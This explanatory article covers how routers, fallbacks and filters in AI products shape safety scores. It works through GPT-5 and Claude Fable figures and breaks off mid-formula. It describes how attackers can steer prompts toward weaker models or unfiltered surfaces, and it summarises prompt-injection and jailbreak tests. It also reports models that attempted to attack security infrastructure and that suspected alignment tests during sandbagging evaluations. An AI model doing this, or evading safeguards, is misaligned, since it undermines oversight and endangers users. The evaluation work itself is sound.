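# What Outside Evaluators Need to Know About an AI System's Parts to Interpret Its Safety Results

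## What does a safety score measure when the tested product has many parts?

An AI product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant is usually several pieces of software under one name. The central piece is a model, which in most products is a large language model, a neural network that learns to write from very large amounts of text. The developer surrounds the model with components that screen requests, add instructions, choose between models, look things up or block answers. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), treats the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product built around it.

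Government institutes, research groups and auditing firms test such products for safety and often report the result as a number, such as a 95% refusal rate on harmful requests. Evaluators outside the company mostly see only their inputs and the product's outputs. When a harmful request brings no harmful answer, the model may have refused, a filter may have blocked the request, or a weaker model that could not have helped anyway may have replied. These events can look the same to the evaluator, but they support different conclusions about the product.

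### The path of a request

Suppose a user photographs the label of a laboratory chemical and asks a chat app what the substance reacts with. The chat app is the surface, the route by which the user reaches the system. Other surfaces include coding tools and programming interfaces (APIs), through which other companies' software sends requests. Developers can attach different parts to different surfaces. With Anthropic's Claude Fable models, for example, a blocked request in the chat app usually passes to another Claude model automatically, but API customers have to set this up themselves, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

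An input filter reads the request early on. A filter is a classifier, often a small AI model, that runs separately from the main model and blocks, alters or diverts what it flags. A fallback hands a flagged or over-limit request to a different model. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a system that re-routes a biology request to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill, when a classifier flags it. The checks on Fable also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

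Some systems contain a router, which decides which of several models answers. In June 2026, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot could choose among two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models, based on the complexity of the request and which models were available. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) said the list would change over time. Users can see which model replied by hovering over the answer. Other products use a cascade, in which a cheaper model tries first and passes only some requests to a stronger one. Testing either kind of system can produce a blended score, a single figure computed from the answers of more than one model.

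The chosen model receives the user's question along with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer or the business that runs the app on matters such as tone and permitted topics. A modality encoder turns the photograph into a form the language model can process. The model is a snapshot, one fixed version of the network's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. That training normally includes practice in refusing harmful requests, so part of the protection is in the weights. The model may call tools to answer, such as a web search or a program that runs code. A harness supplies those tools, along with memory, retries and a working loop. An output filter checks the answer and may cut it off partway.

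The order varies between products, and some protections have no visible effect on any single exchange. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for the company's Astra model, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline abuse detection. OpenAI also applies a stricter setting to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Two people who type the same words into the same app may therefore be using different configurations (the exact set of parts and settings in force at the time).

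### What the number counts

An evaluator computes a black-box safety score from inputs and outputs alone. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the system declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that a tester achieves, often with jailbreaks, which are rewordings and tricks that get around the system's protections. Task success is the share of assigned jobs that the system completes, and a high score is a warning sign when the job is breaking into a practice network. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) notes that another language model often does the grading.

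Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the attack success rate an exact form. A system L answers a prompt P under a configuration φ, which covers the system prompt, the degree of randomness and any other settings that govern L. A judge J returns 1 if the answer meets the attacker's goal and 0 if it does not. In the simplest case, with one try at each of n prompts, the score is

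ASR = (1/n) Σ J(L(Pᵢ; φ); Pᵢ).

The formula includes the configuration φ, so a change to φ can change the score while the model's name stays the same. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in front of Fable 5. In Anthropic's own tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. A refusal rate measured in July would describe a product that users could no longer reach after the update, although both versions were called Fable 5.

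The method of counting successes matters as much. An earlier study gave Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, undisguised harmful prompts once each and reported a success rate of 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues took the same prompts, drew 50 answers to each at high randomness, and counted a success if any of the 50 worked, which gave a rate of 0.83. The two studies used different judges, but repeated tries alone explain most of such a gap. A prompt that works with probability p on one try works at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, which for a 1% chance and 392 tries is 98%.

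Judges also introduce errors. In a worked example from the same paper, attacks truly succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It makes more false alarms than misses on one system and more misses than false alarms on the other, so the expected measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A judge could plausibly also err at different rates on a filter's stock message and a model's own polite refusal, because they are different kinds of text.

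### What a score can be evidence for

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three claims that a test may support, and recommends that evaluators state which one they mean and give details of the tested system.

A capability claim is about what a system can do when someone tries hard to get its strongest performance, which is called elicitation. Refusals can hide capability, because a model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* therefore includes breaking safeguards among the ways to measure capability. Evaluators can also test a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, but the developer has to supply it.

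Testing the strength of safeguards requires switching on the protections an attacker would meet and using an attack as strong as that attacker could credibly mount. Comparing two models requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and some knowledge of which protections surrounded each model. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. A reader would have to know whether the system's classifiers were running in those tests before crediting the model with the whole gain, and OpenAI does not state that alongside the figures.

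Evaluators also make claims about propensity, meaning what a system tends to do of its own accord, such as deceiving its user or exceeding its permissions. OpenAI's playbook does not settle how outsiders should test for this, since a harness that supports longer tasks may also change the kinds of misbehaviour that appear. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI models requires developers to examine propensities as a source of risk beyond capabilities. When OpenAI tempted GPT-5.6 Sol to attack surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task, the model tried in 56% of test runs. The production safeguards were off, which is appropriate for measuring the model's own tendencies, but OpenAI warns that the figure does not describe normal use.

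A safety score can accurately describe a whole product without showing how the model inside it would behave alone. Suppose an evaluator sends a chat app 1,000 requests for help with dangerous biology and gets 50 harmful answers, a refusal rate of 95%. The app's input filter blocked 900 requests, and the model refused 50 of the remaining 100 and answered the other 50. The 95% figure is sound evidence about the app's safeguards against these requests, since anyone who sent them would have got an answer one time in twenty. But it doesn't show how often the model would refuse without the filter. The model's 50% refusal rate on the requests that reached it is also a poor guide, because the filter had probably removed the most blatant ones. A business that uses the same model through an API with no filter might see a refusal rate of 50% or 90%, and the evaluator can't tell which from this test.

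The 95% refusal rate doesn't measure capability either, since the 50 answers could be expert advice or nonsense and the 950 refusals don't show what the model knows. The rate also wouldn't justify ranking this model above another model that refused 90% of the same requests with no filter in front of it.

The opposite mistake is to test a model alone and draw conclusions about the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions that come from judging a whole system by one of its parts. For example, a model that answers half of all dangerous requests in a laboratory test may be part of a product that blocks almost all of them.

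### How far an evaluator can see

How easily an evaluator can avoid these errors depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the categories of access used in much of the later debate. With black-box access, an evaluator can design inputs, send them and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the system, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its internal activity and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access is information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

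Written records of a model's reasoning are another kind of grey-box information, and they can change how a score is interpreted. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high marks might lead the developer to block its release. The model's answers were almost perfect. But in 52% of the samples, the reasoning records showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. OpenAI acknowledges that this is a reason for caution about the good result.

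For questions about a system's parts, the most useful access may not require the model's weights. A copy of the weights would not reveal that a separate filter sits in front of the model on one surface but not on another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) discusses access to the "model skeleton", which shows the type of model, how many components a system has and how they interact, without the weights. This access cannot establish how the system will behave, but it can expose a mismatch between a company's description and the product.

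Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing is not enough for a rigorous audit. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs without fixing the underlying flaw. They add that black-box access hides which subsystems a product contains and prevents evaluators from studying its input and output filters separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates the problem with a jailbreak that defeats a safeguard in the system prompt by threatening the model with deletion. The evaluator learns that the safeguard failed, but not why or which components were responsible.

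*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in testing but common in use. If the condition occurs with probability ε in each of m tests, an evaluator should expect to meet it mε times. The paper proves that no black-box method can reliably estimate the risk in use while mε is small. When mε equals 1, the chance of never meeting the condition is roughly 37%. The proof concerns conditions inside a model, but a stricter setting for suspect accounts, or a router that behaves differently at busy hours, could produce the same pattern. An evaluator who knows that such a setting exists can ask the developer to switch it on instead of relying on chance.

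*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), a blog post by a commercial algorithm auditor, concedes that black-box access prevents auditors from studying components separately but denies that this is a flaw. It argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that locating the fault is a job for the engineers who fix it. The blogger also works from records of how a system treated real people, which avoids guesswork about inputs. Cen and Alur, who are more moderate, note that most people also use ChatGPT as a black box. They argue that evidence from querying the product is tied to the actual system more directly than training data or design documents can be. They consider black-box access the minimum an audit needs, but accept that it is sometimes insufficient.

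The auditors have the stronger argument when the claim is about harm to the users of one surface during one period, because filters and fallbacks protect those users as effectively as a model's own refusals do. But Cen and Alur's assurance that black-box results match behaviour in practice holds only if the evaluator tested the configuration that people use, and a product awaiting release has no records of how it treated real users. The blogger's own standard is that a system should pass its tests consistently. An evaluator who does not know which part produced a pass has little basis for expecting the system to pass again on the API or after the next filter update.

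## When several models answer under one name, whose safety is being scored?

A product name such as ChatGPT or Claude Fable 5 can cover several models. An evaluator who sends a prompt to the product scores whichever model answers it, and a different model may answer the same prompt when a customer sends it a month later.

### Four ways to reach a different model

Routers, cascades and fallbacks change the model at different points. A router chooses a model before any has answered, a cascade moves to another model only after checking the cheap model's answer, and a fallback switches models after a classifier raises a flag. When a user reaches a usage limit by sending too many messages, a smaller model handles the rest, regardless of what the user wrote.

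These arrangements distort tests in different ways. Rewording a prompt may set off a classifier or change which model a router picks, so two testers who word a prompt slightly differently could score different models. A usage limit is more likely to affect a tester who runs a thousand prompts through one account. The first few hundred answers might come from the full model and the rest from its small substitute, in which case the order of the prompts would affect the result.

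OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how ChatGPT divided questions among several models when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answered most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, took the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, a mini version of each model took over. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but OpenAI published separate safety scores for the two main models, so readers can easily calculate how routing could change a score.

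### The arithmetic of a blended score

Suppose a test has n prompts and model k answers nₖ of them. The product's average score is

S = Σ wₖ × sₖ,

where wₖ = nₖ/n is the share of the test prompts that model k answers, and sₖ is model k's average score on those prompts. The formula describes the finished test exactly. It carries over to the product's users only if their requests reach the models in the same proportions and each model does equally well on the requests it gets. If users' traffic has shares w′ₖ and scores s′ₖ instead, the error is

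S′ − S = Σ (w′ₖ − wₖ) × sₖ + Σ w′ₖ × (s′ₖ − sₖ).

The sum with the changed shares measures the effect of a different mix of models, and the sum with the changed scores measures the effect of each model facing different prompts.

The jailbreak tests of GPT-5 give an idea of how large the effect of the mix can be. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests and used an automated grader to judge whether each answer was unsafe. On prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995 and gpt-5-main scored 0.934, so their failure rates were 0.5% and 6.6%. Assume for the moment that each model keeps its rate whichever prompts it receives. If a tenth of the prompts go to gpt-5-main, the product fails on

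0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 6.6% = 1.1%

of them. If nine tenths go to gpt-5-main, it fails on 6.0%. The failure rate rises more than fivefold with no change to either model. On prompts about violence, where the scores were 0.999 and 0.948, the same shift in routing raises the failure rate from 0.6% to 4.7%. An evaluator who tested only gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI also offered directly through its API, would have found almost no failures and learned nothing about the model that answered most questions in ChatGPT.

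In practice the rates would not stay fixed, because a router sorts prompts by features that may also affect how dangerous they are. Suppose half the jailbreak prompts are plain and half are elaborate, and that gpt-5-main fails on 1% of the plain ones and 12.2% of the elaborate ones, while gpt-5-thinking fails on 0.1% and 0.9%. These invented figures average out to the published 6.6% and 0.5%. The product fails on about 1% of prompts if the router sends the elaborate ones to gpt-5-thinking and the plain ones to gpt-5-main, and on about 6% if it does the reverse. Each model answers half the prompts in both cases, so an evaluator who knew only the shares and both models' average scores could not tell which failure rate the product had.

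An attacker can also influence the routing. If "think hard about this" steers a request towards gpt-5-thinking, a short, casual-looking request may well stay with gpt-5-main. A test set of long, intricate jailbreaks could then mostly measure gpt-5-thinking, the safer model, while real attackers learn to write prompts that reach gpt-5-main.

OpenAI also retrained the router continually on live data, including when users switched models, which answers they preferred and how often answers were correct. A safety score from August therefore might not have described the product in October, even if both models had stayed the same. None of the signals OpenAI names measures safety, although its list may be incomplete. If users switch models after a refusal, retraining on those switches might lead the router to send similar requests to another model.

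### Where a cascade stops

A cascade checks the cheaper model's answer before deciding whether to call another model, but this doesn't necessarily make it safer than a system that picks a model before seeing any answer. The check typically estimates whether the answer is good enough, and a fluent, confident answer to a harmful request can score very well.

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to the cascade. The cheap model complies with 20, and the stronger model would comply with only 5. If the check accepts all the cheap model's answers, including its refusals, the stronger model never receives the requests. The product then complies with 20 requests, and the stronger model's better training has no effect.

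The result can be worse than that if the check looks for helpful answers, treats a refusal as a failed attempt, and passes the request up. The stronger model then receives the 80 refused requests and, at its usual rate of 5%, complies with 4 of them. The cascade complies with 24 requests in total, more than either model would alone. An evaluator who had tested the two models separately would expect a figure between 5 and 20. To predict 24, they would need to know how the stopping rule treats refusals.

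### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made fallback a practical problem for independent testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model with the same weights. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners with some safeguards lifted. It released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with classifiers to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request a classifier flagged. Two days after the release, Anthropic revised the card to add frontier AI development to the topics that triggered a fallback.

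In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions. The figure is an average over early users. Someone who used Fable 5 for virology would have encountered fallbacks far more often, and so would a safety evaluator, whose prompts tend to be about the topics that the classifiers cover.

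In Claude's apps, the switch was automatic and the user saw a notice. In the API, a flagged request returned only a stated reason for the block, unless the developer had written a retry or opted in to a fallback on Anthropic's servers. With the server fallback, the response recorded the switch. Some other interfaces always fell back, and developers could not turn this off.

One flagged message can also affect the messages after it. According to Anthropic's current help page, which covers Fable 5 and its successors 5.1 and 5.2, the conversation stays on the Opus model after a switch unless the user changes it back. If an evaluator puts fifty prompts into one conversation and the third is a biology question, the remaining forty-seven may therefore be testing Opus. Fifty separate conversations would give a different mix of models. If the user turns automatic switching off, a blocked request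 pauses the conversation instead. The substitute now depends on the topic, with Opus 5 taking flagged requests about biology, chemistry and AI development, and Opus 4.8 taking those about offensive hacking. No model answers requests that try to extract the model's reasoning.

Anthropic's cyber results for Fable 5 depend on how flagged requests are handled. For the launch announcement, Anthropic ran hacking tests in a mode that blocked flagged requests, and concluded that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. In the system card, Anthropic explains that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because Opus 4.8 takes them over. Both statements are accurate. The launch result shows that the classifiers kept Fable 5's own hacking skills out of reach, at least when nobody tried to evade them. It doesn't describe the app, where a user who asked for the same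 help would still have received whatever Opus 4.8 provided.

### How independent testers scored Fable 5

Outside testers could not get access to Mythos 5, so they had to decide how to handle the requests Fable 5 did not answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their choices and results. Most of these tests measured capability, but safety tests have the same scoring problem.

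| Test | Opus 4.8's answers included | Refusals scored as failures | Tasks Fable 5 answered alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 53% | not reported | not reported |
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% | not reported |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% | not reported |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | not reported | 22.8% |

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, published blended scores that included the fallback answers. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and The Decoder reports that these were mainly science questions. The 8% is consistent with Anthropic's figure of under 5%, because Anthropic counted sessions, which can contain many requests, and the index has more hard science than ordinary traffic.

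The fallback share limits what a reader can infer about Fable 5 itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Opus 4.8 answered 9% and the blended score was 53%. Fable 5's score on the rest could be anywhere from 48% (44/91), if Opus 4.8 got all of its questions right, to 58% (53/91), if it got them all wrong. Without a record of which model answered what, nobody can narrow that range. Artificial Analysis (2026) did at least name the combination in a later ranking, which listed the product as "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)".

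The testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The two sets differed by 0.2 points on the company's overall index. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

If both GPQA scores come from the same answers, Opus 4.8 received between 37.6% and 44.4% of the test. The lower bound is the gap between the two scores, which consists of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused them. The upper bound is what remains after subtracting the 55.56% that Fable 5 answered correctly by itself. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered. The 55.56% score is a poor measure of how much science Fable 5 knows, but it fairly describes what a developer would get from the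 API without setting up a fallback.

In a safety test, refusals would raise the score instead, because a refusal usually counts as a pass. An evaluator who sent harmful chemistry questions through the API with no fallback would probably have recorded a nearly perfect score. In the app, the same questions would have gone to Opus 4.8, and the score would have depended on how well Opus 4.8 refused them. Neither result would show how Fable 5 behaves when it answers a harmful question, because Fable 5 would have answered almost none of them.

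Agents' Last Exam raises a different difficulty, because Fable 5's overall score includes tasks that Opus 4.8 finished. The benchmark, from Dawn Song's team at UC Berkeley, has more than 1,500 long professional tasks from 55 occupations, according to BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*. The testers ran Fable 5 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which switched to Opus 4.8 partway through a task when a classifier was triggered. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone, it passed 22.8%, against 23.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. On the tasks with a switch, the pass rate was 17.6%. The composite score was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

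If Fable 5 began a task and Opus 4.8 finished it, the result cannot be attributed to either model alone. The blended-score formula still works if the evaluator treats "both models" as a separate category, but the 17.6% is then a score for tasks that were handed over, and cannot be used as the score for Opus 4.8. The evaluator also cannot safely conclude that the switch made the result five points worse, because the diverted tasks were different and may have been harder or easier to begin with.

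The published figures also fail to add up. A composite of 22.0% from parts scoring 22.8% and 17.6% requires

w = (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) = 0.15,

so about 15% of tasks had a switch. But the testers reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, which would give a composite of 21.0%. Rounding can move the implied share only between about 13% and 17%. The DeepLearning.AI article does not explain the mismatch. The 35% might count every task with at least one refused request, while the 17.6% covers a smaller group, or the testers may have calculated the composite on a different set of tasks. The discrepancy is small in points, but it leaves open whether Opus 4.8 had a hand in one task in seven or one in three.

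The most extreme case is ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that the classifiers diverted every question, and the DeepLearning.AI article also shows a fallback rate of 100%. Opus 4.8 therefore produced all the answers that earned Fable 5 first place.

The mix also changed over time. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after the launch and later re-released it with added safeguards. Mercor, which runs its own benchmarks, tested both releases. The score fell from 69.67% to 50.33% on tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a running system's records. It fell by two points on tasks that involve connecting pieces of software, and barely changed on a separate set of office tasks. Mercor attributes the loss to the safeguards. A tester who kept only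 the overall result might have concluded that the model had become worse at programming in general.

### Identical weights, different results

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives more detail, because Anthropic measured how often the substitutes answered in several of its tests. The two products again have identical weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

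Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the 5.1-point gap is about twice its standard error if the errors are independent. That would be suggestive but not conclusive by itself. The blogger paddo, in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where an earlier, less precise version of its cyber safeguards intervened. If so, the safeguards must have intervened in at least 5% of Fable 5.1's attempts, and in more if Mythos 5.1 would have failed some of those tasks anyway. The benchmark's listed subjects, such as physics simulation and formal proofs, don't include cybersecurity, as paddo points out.

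The safety results are more striking. They concern prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. The table gives results from four of the tests, run without the extra prompt injection safeguards that Anthropic adds in many of its products. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published totals.

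| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share that fell back | Attacks that succeeded after fallback | Attacks that succeeded on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, standard attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Browser use | 16% | about 12% | about 0.9% |
| Benchmark of known attacks | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

In the coding tests, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. The standard attacker succeeded 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1. This matches the blended-score formula almost exactly, with attacks succeeding on 9.77% of the 95% of requests answered by Opus 4.8 and on none of the other 5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.68% in the same test, less than a third of Fable 5.1's rate, but Opus 4.8 also answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. The headline figures therefore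 largely compare two products that both relied on Opus 4.8, to different degrees.

Despite the zeros in the last column, Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the attacks that Opus 4.8 received. The classifier determined which requests reached Fable 5.1, and the 369 it answered may have been milder than the thousands it did not. Gray Swan also trained the attacker against earlier Claude models, so its attacks were probably better suited to Opus 4.8 than to a new model. The browser test has the same problem, because its attacks were developed against Opus 4.7. Sending the same attacks to Mythos 5.1 without a cyber classifier would give a cleaner comparison, but Anthropic focused its prompt injection tests on the public version.

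Even so, the results are good evidence about the product. A Fable 5.1 user whose coding session looked like cyber work was in practice relying on Opus 4.8's defences. In the browser test, the session fell back to Opus 4.8 in 11% of attempts and to Opus 5 in 5%. Of the 29 successful attacks, 20 were against Opus 4.8 and one was against Opus 5. Attacks therefore succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts that fell back to Opus 4.8 and 2% of those that fell back to Opus 5. Opus 5 seems to resist attacks much better, although the numbers are small and the classifiers sent the two models different material.

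A fallback does not always weaken the product. In the benchmark of 1,804 known attacks, one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that fell back and four succeeded in the 5,471 runs that did not, which are nearly the same rate. For the older Fable 5, the rate was slightly lower with fallback than without it. With the product's strongest protections on, no attack in the browser test succeeded against Fable 5.1.

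The divergence makes more sense given whom each protection is for. Anthropic diverts hacking requests to Opus 4.8 so that a malicious user gets help from a less capable model. This can protect the public even though Opus 4.8 is easier to hijack. But in a prompt injection the user is the victim, so the same substitution can put them in more danger. A single safety score would mix the two effects.

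Anthropic found a similar trade-off in a broader audit, in which one model probed another in about 720 simulated scenarios and a third graded the behaviour. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the substitutes answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. According to Anthropic, the substitutes are also less capable of giving dangerous help, and scores this low mostly reflect willingness to give slight help. Some of Mythos 5.1's advantage may have come from blocked conversations, since it ran with most of the same classifiers, which could end a conversation but not pass it to another model. Still, the result corrects Anthropic's inference at the launch of Fable 5 that Fable's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos because the underlying model was the same. The shared model is a good reason to expect similar behaviour only when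 that model produces the answer.

### What the evaluator has to ask for

Evaluators first need a list of the models behind the name, including those that answer flagged requests in its place and the small versions that take over after a usage limit. They can then test each model separately, if the developer provides a way to fix the model for the length of a test. Someone testing Fable 5.1 would not have known from the name alone to look at Opus 4.8, where most of the successful injections occurred. The question also applies beyond the Fable models, since Anthropic has similar help pages on model switching for Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

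The routing rule determines which prompts reach which model. Evaluators need to know what triggers a switch, whether the switch lasts for the rest of the conversation, what happens on each surface, how a cascade treats refusals, and when the developer last changed any of this. For most purposes, they don't need the router's code. A developer may object that disclosing a detailed rule would help attackers avoid the stricter route. That is a reason to give evaluators the details in confidence, but it is hard to keep the fallback's existence and the substitute's name secret from users who see a notice at each switch.

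If every answer is labeled with the model that produced it, evaluators can calculate each model's share of the answers and its score in their own test. Claude's apps show the name of the model that answered, but in the tests of Fable 5, Claude Code recorded each switch between models in a separate log event, so testers had to search the logs and match each event to a task. In long tasks, every step needs a label, or a task that switches models halfway will count towards the wrong model.

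Evaluators also need the shares in real use, which only the developer can supply. A single overall percentage is not enough, because the models' scores depend on what kind of prompt they receive. With figures for each type of prompt, an evaluator can estimate the score in use as

S′ = Σ v(c) × w(k|c) × s(k,c),

summed over every type of prompt c and every model k. Here v(c) is how common the type is among users, w(k|c) is the share of that type that goes to model k, and s(k,c) is the model's score on it. In the invented GPT-5 example, take the router that sends elaborate jailbreaks to gpt-5-main. The product failed on about 6% of prompts when half of them were elaborate. If only one real jailbreak in ten is elaborate, the estimate falls to 1.3%.

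That estimate would suit a claim about how often ordinary use goes wrong. It would be misleading as a claim about a determined attacker, who can send elaborate prompts every time and would succeed with 12.2% of them. For claims about the strength of safeguards, evaluators should report the score on the weakest route an attacker can reliably reach and the capability of the model it leads to.

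## How do filters around a model change the meaning of a safety score?

Even when a single model answers every request, a safety score can depend more on the filters than on the model. A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests can get the same score as one that complies with half of them but has a good filter. A customer with permission to bypass the filter would find the second model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

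### How the filters work

An input classifier checks the user's request, often along with the earlier conversation, and can block it before the model writes anything. It has to predict from the request what the answer might contain. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, so it can catch harm that wasn't apparent from the request, although the user may already have seen part of the answer.

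A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Probes add little computation because the model produces those numbers anyway. Anthropic says a probe in Claude Fable 5 screens all traffic for signs of cyber misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. Developers train each probe for a particular model, so test results for the filters on one model are only a rough guide to how they would perform on another.

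In account-level enforcement, the developer searches stored traffic for patterns of abuse across many requests and restricts or closes the accounts responsible. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Enforcement limits how many prompts an attacker can send, but it doesn't change the answer to any single prompt. If each request has probability h of getting a harmful answer and probability d of getting the account closed, an attacker can expect about h/d harmful answers per account, or two if h is 1% and d is 0.5%. Evaluators with permission to attack a product presumably keep their accounts, so their tests tend to leave this protection out.

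### Two products with the same harm rate

Let c be the chance that the model complies with a harmful request, and m the chance that the filters miss the exchange, given that the model complies. The harm rate is the share of harmful requests that bring the user a harmful answer:

h = c × m.

Suppose product A has no filter and its model complies with 1% of harmful requests. Product B's model complies with 50%, but its filters miss only 2% of those cases. Both products therefore give harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests. An evaluator who sent 10,000 harmful requests to each would expect about 100 harmful answers from each, and could not tell from those totals that B's model complies fifty times as often as A's.

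If an input filter blocks a request, the model never receives it, so c has to include how the model would have responded. An evaluator can measure c only by switching the filters off or running them in shadow mode, which records their decisions without enforcing them.

The formula needs another term when a flagged request passes to a different model, as it does in Fable 5. If the filters flag a share f of harmful requests and the substitute complies with a share s of those, the harm rate becomes

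h = c × m + f × s.

Suppose product B's filters flag 60% of harmful requests and the substitute model complies with 5% of those flagged. The harm rate is then 4% instead of 1%, and three-quarters of the harmful answers come from the substitute, although a weaker model's answers may do less damage.

### When the filter is missing

Developers exempt some customers from filters on purpose, as Anthropic did when it gave a few partners Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber filters. It also planned a programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber ones. If exempt customers send a share e of all harmful requests, and the model treats everyone alike, the harm rate is

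h = c × (e + (1 − e) × m).

When e is 1%, product B's harm rate rises from 1% to about 1.5%, while product A's stays at 1%. The rate is 50% for anyone using an exempt account of product B, including someone who stole the password.

An unfiltered surface has a similar effect, except that attackers can choose to use it. If product B's chat app has filters and its API does not, the average harm rate across both means little, because a determined attacker will use the API and get a harmful answer half the time.

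If the weights leak, the filters stay behind on the developer's servers, and whoever obtains the weights can also train away the refusals. In *Position*, a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note that users of openly released models can easily reverse this kind of safety training. Both products would then comply with nearly everything, and the danger would depend on each model's abilities. Anthropic judges that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights, but it doubts that such states are prioritising this. Evaluators can't assess that risk by testing Fable 5 with its filters on.

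### Layers that fail together

Fable 5 combines trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of misuse, an approach known as defence in depth. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if they failed independently. But a request disguised well enough to fool one layer is more likely to fool the next, so the combined miss rate is probably higher.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 harmful requests, 900 blatant and 100 disguised. The model refuses all the blatant ones and complies with 50 of the disguised ones, so its compliance rate is 5%. The filter misses 1% of the blatant requests and 60% of the disguised ones. Because the model complies only with disguised requests, the correct miss rate to use is 60%, and users get about 30 harmful answers, a rate of 3%. An evaluator who tested the filter separately on all 1,000 requests would find an average miss rate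 of 6.9%. Multiplying that by 5% gives a harm rate of 0.35%, which underestimates the harm almost ninefold.

In general, if two layers miss requests of type x at rates m₁(x) and m₂(x), and fail independently within each type, then

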